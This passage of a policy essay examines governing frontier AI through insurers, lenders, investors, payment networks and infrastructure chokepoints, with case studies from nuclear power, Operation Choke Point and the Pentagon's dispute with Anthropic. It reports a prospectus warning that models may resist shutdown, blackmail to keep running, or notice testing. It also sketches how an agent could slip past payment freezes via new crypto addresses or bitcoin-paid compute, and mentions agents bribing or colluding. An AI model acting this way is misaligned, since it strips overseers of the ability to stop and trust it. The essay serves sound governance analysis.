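Scholars disagree about how often insurers do this kind of work. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that competition discourages it. In Trout's account of their argument, when an insurer pays to make its clients safer, rivals can win those clients with lower premiums because they didn't pay for the improvement. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can do better. Trout also cites research that found that insurers of company directors often did little to prevent corporate misconduct, and that insurers of employers concentrated on teaching them to avoid discrimination lawsuits, not on improving the workplace.

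A single compulsory insurer might have a reason to keep standards low, even though it would have no rivals. Under negligence law, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry, so the insurer's clients lose fewer cases if usual practice is undemanding. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The developer would then gain less from hiding evidence of carelessness, though it could still benefit from hiding evidence that its model caused the harm.

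Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the failings of cyber insurance. By Trout's account, they find that cyber insurers struggle to judge how secure a company's systems are and set premiums largely by easily checked facts such as its size and sector. Two hospitals of the same size might then pay much the same, however well each protects its network. This is close to the bottom row of the table, where the firm gets no reward for the precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff also find that cyber insurers help clients hire lawyers who hide damaging information, which protects the client in court but can leave the security weakness in place.

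Trout answers with cyber insurers' claims record. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they earned that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, but later returned to their earlier level relative to premiums.

These figures show that insurers can sell cyber cover at a profit, but not that their clients had fewer breaches. Trout concedes that they reveal little about how accurately insurers price individual companies, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes account for part of the profit. His stronger reply is that insurers can require a precaution even if they can't price it, as with multi-factor authentication. He adds that a premium based only on size would make it more expensive to deploy AI widely, which might restrain the race.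 But such a premium would work like a tax on all developers, and none could lower it by being more careful.

Insurers also do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19, but insurers that covered businesses for lost trade had not and suffered heavy losses. After 11 September 2001, insurers stopped offering affordable terrorism cover. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers might likewise stop covering AI after a disaster, and that the economic damage from losing cover could far exceed that of the disaster. Losing cover would hurt careful companies as well as the one that caused the disaster. Trout proposes that the mandate require insurers to search regularly for new threats.

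### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is Trout's main example of insurers improving safety. In the industry's early days, nobody would insure a reactor. The Price-Anderson Act made American operators buy insurance and provided government backing for the largest losses. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases premiums partly on what it finds.

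Operators already had this cover at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout grants that sceptics have a point here, though nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without the inspections. After the accident, the operators saw that one company's failure could turn the public against them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective example of industry self-regulation.

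The timing supports his argument for acting early. A 1975 amendment had already made every operator share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after it happened. The operators set up the mutual only after a major accident had occurred.

A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other operators pressed the two to settle. A mutual insurer for AI would belong to the developers it was supposed to police, and they might prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

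The insurers' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. The institute mostly relied on peer pressure, but in one case it forced out two of an owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the commission. An American AI mutual couldn't make the same threat today, because frontier developers don't need a federal licence to operate.

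## The case for investors, lenders and payment firms as enforcers

Most American frontier developers need outside money to operate, though none of them needs a licence. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors and lenders will have to fund whatever its revenue doesn't cover, and they can ask questions, set terms or refuse. The case for financial enforcement is that those terms could include AI safety. Payment firms can stop an AI agent directly when its task involves spending money, such as booking hotel rooms.

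### How companies pay for data centres

Amazon, Google and Meta now pay for data centres by selling shares and bonds as well as from their profits. Others use private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. The borrower is often a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project, so the lenders have a claim on that data centre and its rent but not on the AI company that uses it.

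Companies can also lease chips or borrow against them. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. In 2023 CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, borrowed $2.3 billion using its Nvidia chips as collateral.

| Source of money | Who could set an AI condition | When |
|---|---|---|
| Company cash | Nobody outside the company | Never |
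| New shares | Buyers, the banks selling the shares, the stock exchange | Before the sale, and afterwards by voting |
| Bonds | The first buyers | When the company issues them |
| Bank loan or private credit | The lenders | Before signing and before each payout |
| Lease of a building or chips | The owner | Before signing and at renewal |
| Loan secured on chips | The lenders | As for other loans, but after a default they can also take the chips |

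The Abilene campus combines several of these: a joint venture, a construction loan, a long lease, and chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. If the lenders, led by JPMorgan, had wanted the campus to serve only developers that pass an independent safety audit, they would have had to require the joint venture to put that condition in its lease, because they have no contract with OpenAI. The tenant would then have had to pass the condition on until it reached OpenAI's contract.

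The lenders' best opportunity to set conditions was before they signed. Construction lenders usually pay out a loan in instalments as the work progresses, so they could also have asked for proof of an audit before each payment. After the last instalment, their main remaining threat would be to declare a default and demand early repayment or take over the buildings. But by then they would be relying on the tenant's rent for repayment, and a default could put that rent at risk over a violation that had not cost them any money.

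### Why a company with cash is harder to reach

A company that builds from its own cash flow doesn't need to satisfy a lender or find buyers for its shares. Investors have the most influence over a company just before they fund it, and much less afterwards.

Anthropic, for example, expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to invest another $26 billion privately. Added to the cash Anthropic already had, that makes about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments that fall due within a year. Anthropic could therefore probably refuse new investors' terms throughout 2027, but its longer-term commitments are so large that it may well need new investors later.

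On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models are safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The money makes it easier for the company to delay a risky model, but also to ignore a shareholder who asks for more caution.

The six companies in the private sale could be harder for Anthropic to ignore, because they make chips or rent out computing capacity. Anthropic could replace one pension fund's money with another's, but it couldn't easily replace TSMC. But all six stand to earn more when AI companies buy more computing.

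### Why investors might want safer AI

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that financial self-interest can support regulation, although they don't think markets alone can protect society. They propose four mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement standards set by large buyers, and due diligence (the checks investors make before committing money). A developer that expects investors to examine its models, security and legal exposure has a reason to fix problems beforehand.

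They express an investor's view of a project as its risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Suppose an investor values a developer at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. In an invented example, a careful developer offers an expected return of $10 billion with a variation of $4 billion, and a hasty one offers $11 billion with a variation of $8 billion. If λ is 0.5, the careful developer is worth $8 billion to the investor and the hasty one $7 billion, so the investor backs the careful one. If λ is 0.1, they are worth $9.6 billion and $10.2 billion, so the investor backs the hasty one.

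Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low when enthusiasm for AI is high, which implies that investors reward caution least when they are most eager to invest. The formula also covers only the investor's returns. If an agent defrauds a thousand hotels and nobody can make its developer pay, the fraud doesn't reduce the developer's value to investors.

Poor information is another obstacle, since it might make investors too timid or too bold. Tomei and colleagues want developers to disclose the same facts in the same format, including how they test their models against attack and how they allocate computing capacity. Investors could then compare developers, and insurers and large customers could use the same disclosures.

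Tomei and colleagues' main example of investor pressure is BP, whose Deepwater Horizon rig caused a huge oil spill in 2010. BP lost $105 billion in market value, 55% of the total, and they credit investors with making it disclose more about its risks and put $5 billion a year into moving towards renewable energy. But the pressure came after the disaster, and investing in renewable energy doesn't make oil rigs safer. The effect also didn't last, as BP cut its planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year in February 2025, after the activist fund Elliott had bought a stake.

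### Loan covenants, credit ratings and insurance

A loan covenant could require a developer to undergo yearly audits, report serious incidents within days and get any legally required approvals before releasing a model. If the developer broke these terms, the lender could charge more interest, withhold the rest of the loan or demand early repayment. Lenders have some reason to want such terms, because a serious accident could leave a borrower unable to repay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that an incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A bank that lends to several developers therefore has an interest in how careful each of them is.

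Debt can also make a developer less willing to delay a model. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue depends on customer usage while many of its computing costs are fixed, and the company acknowledges that slow growth could raise the risk of default. It expects to owe Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic then held back a new model for 90 days, it would still pay about $9.3 billion under that arrangement alone.

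A standard loan covenant that requires a minimum level of revenue or cash would penalise a company for delaying a launch for safety reasons. Lenders who wanted caution would have to add an exception, perhaps one that relaxes the requirement when an independent auditor confirms that the delay is for safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. A lender could ask for the same forecast before signing the loan agreement.

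Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so an upgrade would give Anthropic more potential lenders and probably cheaper debt. If the agencies counted safety practices, a developer could earn a better rating by improving them. But the agencies would count only dangers that might stop the borrower from repaying. They also couldn't usefully grade the risk of extinction, because Anthropic's stock and bonds would then "perform identically", as thezvi points out.

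Lenders also decide what insurance a borrower must carry. They already require cover for the data centre, and they could also require liability cover for the AI models that run in it. The liability insurer would then have its own reasons to inspect the developer. Borrowers would struggle to get cover for catastrophes, because insurers sell so little of it.

### What developers must tell investors

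A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its material risks in a prospectus. If the prospectus contains false statements or serious omissions, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that underwrote the sale. The banks therefore have a reason to check an AI developer's safety claims in a prospectus, which they don't have for claims in a blog post.

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages to them. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that models may resist shutdown or use blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also says that AI may eventually develop too fast for the company to evaluate new models and make them safe.

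A regulator could learn something from the less dramatic passages of Anthropic's draft IPO filing. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company admits its models may notice when it is testing them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also tells investors that the returns on safety spending are unclear, and the draft does not disclose how much it spends. Elsewhere, the company has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

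Anthropic also describes who can stop a release. It may delay or restrict a model if its red team finds abilities that would help cyberattackers. Under its separate safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the company's argument relies heavily on rivals' AI already posing similar risks. Sharma regards these as substantive safeguards but asks whether they would survive the cost of a long delay.

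OpenAI's investors have less to read because the company filed for its listing confidentially. It announced the filing in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the listing in 2027 (ПРАЙМ, *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году*, 2026). A confidential draft becomes public only shortly before a company markets its shares.

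Disclosure law punishes a company for misleading investors, not for being dangerous, so Anthropic can lawfully sell its products and shares after telling the public that the products might contribute to human extinction. Despite such warnings, the company priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, and they rose by more than 34% on the first day. Investors already knew of the dangers, so these prices don't measure the effect of the warnings, but they give no sign that disclosing risks makes it more expensive to raise money.

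The practical benefit may be that more facts become public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that a public company has to answer many more questions, and that this could influence Anthropic as much as its unusual governance does (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

### Shareholder votes and listing rules

Shareholders can usually vote directors out and propose resolutions, for example to demand a safety audit. At Anthropic, other shareholders can't win a vote without the support of the founders, who together control 50.1% of the ordinary votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the share that gives them this power. The founders' majority lets them choose another three directors. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders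 will probably control has to approve the nominee.

Outside investors who thought the trust had abandoned its purpose would struggle to do anything about it. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, they must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, that many votes would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Other shareholder lawsuits remain possible.

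The same arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to release models faster, so whether it makes the company safer depends on the founders and trustees. Founders also have extra voting power at Alphabet and Meta. Large funds have more influence at Microsoft and Amazon, where each share carries one vote.

Stock exchanges can set conditions too. Nasdaq might refuse to list a frontier developer that has no outside safety audit. At present it applies fewer rules to Anthropic than to most companies, because it exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its rules on independent directors. Any new rule would also have to serve the purposes of securities law. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's rules on disclosing directors' race and gender because it found they had too little to do with those purposes. A rule on AI safety would be more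 closely connected to investors' losses but would face the same test.

Removing a company from the exchange would hurt its shareholders, including some who had no choice about buying, without stopping any of its models. Anthropic, for example, could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares however it behaved.

### How little it costs a company when investors sell

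If investors who cared about AI safety sold their shares in every developer that skipped its safety tests, the developers would lose no money directly, because the shares would be bought by other investors. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) explain in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that a sale can affect the company in two ways. The new owners might run it better, which is unlikely if the people who cared most have just left. Or the share price might fall far enough to make new capital more expensive, so the company drops some of its plans.

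The two finance professors estimate the rise in the cost of capital with a short formula:

Rise = market risk premium × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. V is the fraction of the stock market that some investors avoid, γ is the fraction of all investors' money that those investors hold, and ρ is how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. For American funds that select companies on social and environmental grounds, Berk and van Binsbergen use a premium of 6%, a V of 27%, a γ of 2% and a ρ of 0.93. The result is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

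The effect is small partly because so little money is involved, and partly because the two groups of shares are such close substitutes that other investors need only a tiny discount to buy what the campaigners sell. The table shows how the effect changes as the amount of money increases. The last column is only an illustration, because it applies the same rise to $8 billion of debt, while the model deals with shares.

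| Share of money avoiding the companies | Rise in cost of capital | Yearly cost on $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the main estimate | 0.44 basis points | about $350,000 |
| 33%, a high estimate by industry groups | 10.6 basis points | about $8.5 million |
| 60% | about 33 basis points | about $26 million |
| 82% | about 100 basis points | about $80 million |

Tomei and colleagues note that investors managing about 60% of the world's professionally managed money, the share assumed in the 60% row, have endorsed the UN's principles for responsible investment. But endorsement only commits them to consider a company's conduct, and most have not stopped buying.

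AI developers may be harder to replace in a portfolio than the companies in the main estimate. If ρ were 0.8 instead of 0.93, each figure would be about 2.7 times as large, but the first row would still be little more than one basis point.

Berk and van Binsbergen also found that when a company joined an index of socially responsible American firms, its share price rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. Other research has found a larger effect. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study in which companies with clearly worse scores for social and environmental conduct had expected returns 0.13 percentage points a month higher, or about 1.6 points a year. That would be a serious cost, but companies with poor scores may also carry other risks for which investors want compensation.

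Even a full percentage point of extra interest might not change a developer's plans. A $10 billion campus would have about 260 megawatts of capacity by Epoch's rule of thumb, and would earn roughly $6 billion a year by the Carnegie estimates. If the developer borrowed $8 billion of the cost, the extra interest would be $80 million a year, a little over 1% of annual revenue, or about five days' worth. Opening a month late would postpone about $500 million of revenue. Most of that would still arrive later, so the campus would lose only around $120 million of its lifetime value by the Carnegie estimates, but this is still more than a year's extra interest. Lenders could therefore influence a careless developer more by delaying its project than by charging it extra, but only if nobody else offered the money.

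Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that a refusal to invest would delay a profitable project, because other investors would fund it. They think investors achieve more by keeping their shares and voting, or by paying for worthwhile projects that wouldn't otherwise go ahead. Voting has little effect at Anthropic, for the reasons above. Funding such projects might suit safety research that no company would find profitable.

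### Payment controls on AI agents

Lenders and shareholders put pressure on developers over months or years, but a payment firm can stop a single agent in seconds. When an agent pays for a hotel room by card, the request passes from the hotel's payment company through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, and any of them can refuse it. Other people's agents keep working, whereas they would stop if Oracle switched off the machines that OpenAI uses.

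An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't open a bank account in its own name. Somebody has to open one for it, and banks must check who their customers are. These checks help identify whoever runs the agent, unless the account holder used a false identity or lent the account to someone else.

Visa and Mastercard announced services in 2025 that let AI agents make card payments. The agent gets a token in place of the real card number. The cardholder can limit what the agent spends, and the bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card. A law could require banks to issue tokens only to registered agents, or require a person to approve payments above a certain amount.

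Card networks can also make businesses change their practices. In December 2020, after a newspaper column about videos of child abuse on Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. Within days, Pornhub had removed millions of videos from unverified users. Card networks could put similar pressure on companies that sell the services of AI agents. They can act quickly because they don't need a court order, which is also why critics fear this power could be misused for political ends.

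Payment firms know the amount, time and recipient of a payment, but usually not why an agent made it. If one agent bribes another to give up a hotel room, the bribe can look like any other transfer. A bank might notice a thousand payments in a minute, but it would need the agents' messages to tell collusion from ordinary trade. An agent could also break into a hospital's network without buying anything, which would leave payment firms with no transaction to examine.

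Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Stablecoins work at any hour and can suit payments too small for a card. The big issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze them by adding an address to a blocklist in the token's software, which stops the tokens held there from moving. Circle did this in August 2022, when the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, issuers licensed in the United States must be able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order.

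However, the issuer has to know which address to block, and an agent can create a new address and move its money there in seconds. The agent can also exchange its stablecoins for a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, which has no issuer. Any person or agent with the secret key to a bitcoin address can spend what is in it, and no company can freeze the money.

The law has been hard to apply to systems that nobody controls. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no authority to block the parts of Tornado Cash that ran as unchangeable programs, because nobody owned them. The Treasury lifted its sanctions the following March.

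Authorities can still act where cryptocurrency meets the ordinary economy. Exchanges that turn bitcoin into dollars generally have to identify their customers, and most hotels want to be paid in ordinary money. But an AI agent that earned bitcoin could rent computing from a provider that accepts it, without using an exchange or a bank. Only the company renting out the machines could then ask who the customer was. Investigators could often trace the payments later, since bitcoin's transaction record is public, but the agent would already have used the machines.

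## The case against governing AI through chokepoints

The most immediate objection to governing AI through chokepoints is that an official who can cut off a reckless developer's computing, electricity or payments can also cut off a careful one for political reasons. American banking and defence policy both provide evidence for this objection. Opponents also argue that such controls weaken with use, because the people subject to them build substitutes, and that central control is the wrong model for an economy of AI agents.

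### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, lawyers at the US Justice Department proposed to fight consumer fraud through the banks and payment processors that handled fraudulent merchants' money. They called the plan Operation Choke Point, and in 2013 the department issued 60 subpoenas under it.

The controversy over the Justice Department's Operation Choke Point was about lawful businesses. *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a House Oversight Committee staff report, said the operation had forced banks to drop many lawful merchants. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, had published a list of merchant types associated with high-risk activities, including payday lenders, pawnbrokers and sellers of firearms and tobacco. The committee's later report, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's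 (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), accused the FDIC of using the list to influence banks' choice of customers.

The FDIC's Office of Inspector General disagreed with much of this. Its 2015 report, *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point*, calls the agency's part in the operation inconsequential and finds no evidence that the FDIC used the list to target banks. The auditors reviewed 23 banks and found no pressure on them to refuse any listed merchant except payday lenders.

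With payday lenders, though, FDIC staff did use what they called moral suasion, meaning informal persuasion by a bank's own examiners. In two letters, staff discouraged banks from processing payday lenders' payments and gave the risk to the bank's reputation as their main reason. The auditors couldn't establish how often staff sent such letters, because the FDIC kept no central record of them.

The FDIC pressed harder on three banks that lent customers money against their expected tax refunds. To build a case against one of them, it sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. All three banks had stopped offering the loans by April 2012. The auditors criticised the FDIC's methods but concluded that it had acted within its legal powers.

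Officials could make a similar request to a utility or cloud company, which depends on them for many other approvals. The company might drop a developer after a phone call, and the developer would have no order to challenge in court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well, according to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the same product either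 as a danger to national security or as essential.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have made Amazon choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, its partner at New Carlisle, so the contract dispute also threatened Anthropic's supply of computing.

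Judge Rita Lin struck down these measures in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This exclusion covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. Two of three appeal judges upheld it in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. They pointed out that Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests. The law covers the risk that a supplier may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation even without a bad motive,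 according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

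Opponents of chokepoints consider the case worse than ordinary political favouritism, because the government was punishing a developer for keeping safety limits. If officials also controlled grid connections and chip supply, they would have more ways to threaten developers.

Supporters can answer that Hegseth needed no AI law to do this. A government that wants to punish a company already has procurement, tax and export powers, and a statute that allowed a cut-off only for listed safety violations might give officials less discretion than they have now. The courts also stopped the broadest ban. But Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the narrower ban remains in force and that Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, an estimate no court has tested.

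### Surveillance, and how control wears out

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states exploit international networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect").

One example of a chokepoint is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send one another payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get payment records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

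Compute providers' records that reveal an unreported training run could also reveal which company is preparing a new product, or which newspaper has started renting a large number of chips. A register linking AI agents to their owners and payments would be more intrusive, since it could show what people buy, where they travel and which causes they support. Heim and colleagues suggest leaving compute records with the provider until the law requires their release. This would reduce the danger, though a government could still change the law later.

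Farrell and Newman also say that states may overuse these powers, and point to how their targets respond. Jack Lew, then US Treasury secretary, similarly warned in 2016 that too many sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system.

Using a chokepoint can push its targets to build a substitute, as happened with Russia's payment cards. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks that were under US sanctions. Russia built its own processing system, which took over card payments within the country in 2015, and then launched a card called Mir. By the end of 2021, Mir had about a quarter of domestic card payments. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards with their logos kept working in Russian shops because the domestic system was already processing those payments.

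After eight years, however, the substitute protected payments within Russia but not Russians' payments abroad. Their old Visa and Mastercard cards stopped working in other countries, and several Turkish banks stopped accepting Mir in September 2022 after a warning from the US Treasury. Even within Russia, the state had to support Mir by making banks issue the cards to public employees and pensioners.

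A government that withholds an input can also lose a customer permanently. Russia once supplied about 40% of the European Union's gas imports, and its cuts after the invasion of Ukraine pushed Europe into a rapid, expensive search for other sources, according to *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026).

Advanced chips are much harder to replace than a card network, which is mostly software and contracts, so control over chips should erode more slowly. Erosion is also less of a concern when governments use a lever rarely, against serious violations, since few companies would spend billions to escape a penalty they don't expect to face. The concern grows if access to chips and grid connections depends on trade policy, labour standards and environmental goals as well as AI safety, because each added condition gives more companies and countries a reason to find another supplier.

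### Letting agents bargain instead

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, would leave much less to central control. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining were cheap enough. Bargaining is currently too expensive because the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier thinks capable AI agents could do most of this work for almost nothing.

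In one of his examples, a diesel delivery truck can drive down a street or take a detour. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the detour would cost the delivery company $3. If the households on the street would accept $2 in total to put up with the fumes, the truck's agent pays them and the truck drives through. If one family has a child with asthma and its agent asks for $10, the truck takes the detour. This avoids a blanket rule that either bans diesel trucks from the street or lets them all in.

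Some people would demand absurd prices. For a building project that needs many homeowners' consent, Krier suggests that each owner privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine these into one offer. Anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal and gains nothing if it goes through, because everyone is paid the same price. An owner who regularly names huge sums might also have to pay tax on them. At a rate of 1%, for example, an owner who claimed a house was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year.

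By this reasoning, the two agents that competed for a holiday room may simply have made a good bargain, provided the user who lost the room preferred the money.

Krier still leaves a lot to the state:

- Courts enforce the agents' contracts, and criminal law forbids people to use agents for fraud or violence.
- Democratic politics and existing law settle who starts with which rights. If trucks have a right to use the street, the family with the asthmatic child has to pay for the detour, and a poor family may not be able to.
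- The government may pay for basic agents for people who can't afford them.
- The state protects people from violence and sets absolute limits on what agents may do. Nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and Krier accepts that no price could cover a discovery that let one person threaten civilisation.

Much of the case for controlling AI through chokepoints concerns dangers in the last group, and Krier doesn't explain how the state would enforce its limits on an agent whose operator it can't find. His essay is therefore a better argument against using electricity or chip controls in everyday disputes than against having them at all.

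Bargaining would also fail for some dangers short of catastrophe. People can't negotiate over an untested model if they don't know that it might harm them, and a developer without enough assets to cover the damage can't credibly promise to pay for it. Krier expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly, but users may have few alternatives if, as Trout and colleagues report, three providers supply more than 80% of agent deployments.

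### Large sites as targets

A large data centre is conspicuous and a lot of computing depends on it, which makes it easy for a regulator to inspect but also a valuable target for an attacker. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

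Accidents can do as much damage. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, knocked out more than 600 public systems and destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. The next month, a software fault in Amazon's Virginia region disrupted apps, banks and government services in several countries for much of a day.

Companies already concentrate their machines because it is cheaper and because some training jobs need many chips close together, so regulators would not be creating the weakness that comes from concentration. Hiding the sites is also impractical, because Epoch AI can find many of them in satellite images. Regulation would add to the danger, though, if it produced a central list of which models run in which buildings.

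Backup sites protect a service from a drone strike, but they also weaken a court order to cut one site's power.

### Safeguards against misuse

Krier concedes that no outside body can make a government keep a promise not to abuse its power. He hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage abuse. A law on AI cut-offs could add four familiar protections, and the two American cases show why each would be needed.

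| Safeguard | What an AI law could require | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | A list of violations that justify a cut-off, excluding a developer's opinions and its refusal of a government contract | After Operation Choke Point, the FDIC barred its staff from having accounts closed solely because of reputation risk |
| Independent authorisation | Approval from a judge or a body with no stake in the dispute | Hegseth was a party to the dispute with Anthropic and made the decision against it himself |
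| Time limit | An order that lapses unless someone proves it is still necessary | Hegseth's order of March 2026 was still in force in November |
| Appeal | Reasons and a hearing beforehand, or within days in an emergency | The D.C. Circuit ruled on Anthropic's case 206 days after the order |

None of these would stop an official from making a private phone call. The FDIC responded to that problem by requiring its staff to document and report any recommendation that a bank close a customer's account. Its Office of Inspector General also asked whether banks had a meaningful remedy when staff misused moral suasion, or informal pressure. An AI law could similarly require officials to put every request to a utility, lender or compute provider in writing and let the affected developer see it later.

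Emergency exceptions are harder to design. The law Hegseth used already requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision. But the secretary can postpone that notice when there is an urgent national security need. Hegseth declared the matter urgent, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that telling Anthropic promptly afterwards was enough.

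An AI law would need a similar exception, because an agent can do great damage in the time it takes to arrange a hearing. Legislators could let an official order a 72-hour shutdown and require a judge's approval to extend it. By the Carnegie estimates, a mistaken 72-hour shutdown would cost a 100-megawatt AI site about $19 million in revenue. A shutdown of 206 days, as long as Anthropic waited, would cost about $1.3 billion, so a small developer could go bankrupt before it won its appeal.

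## Can a determined developer get around the controls?

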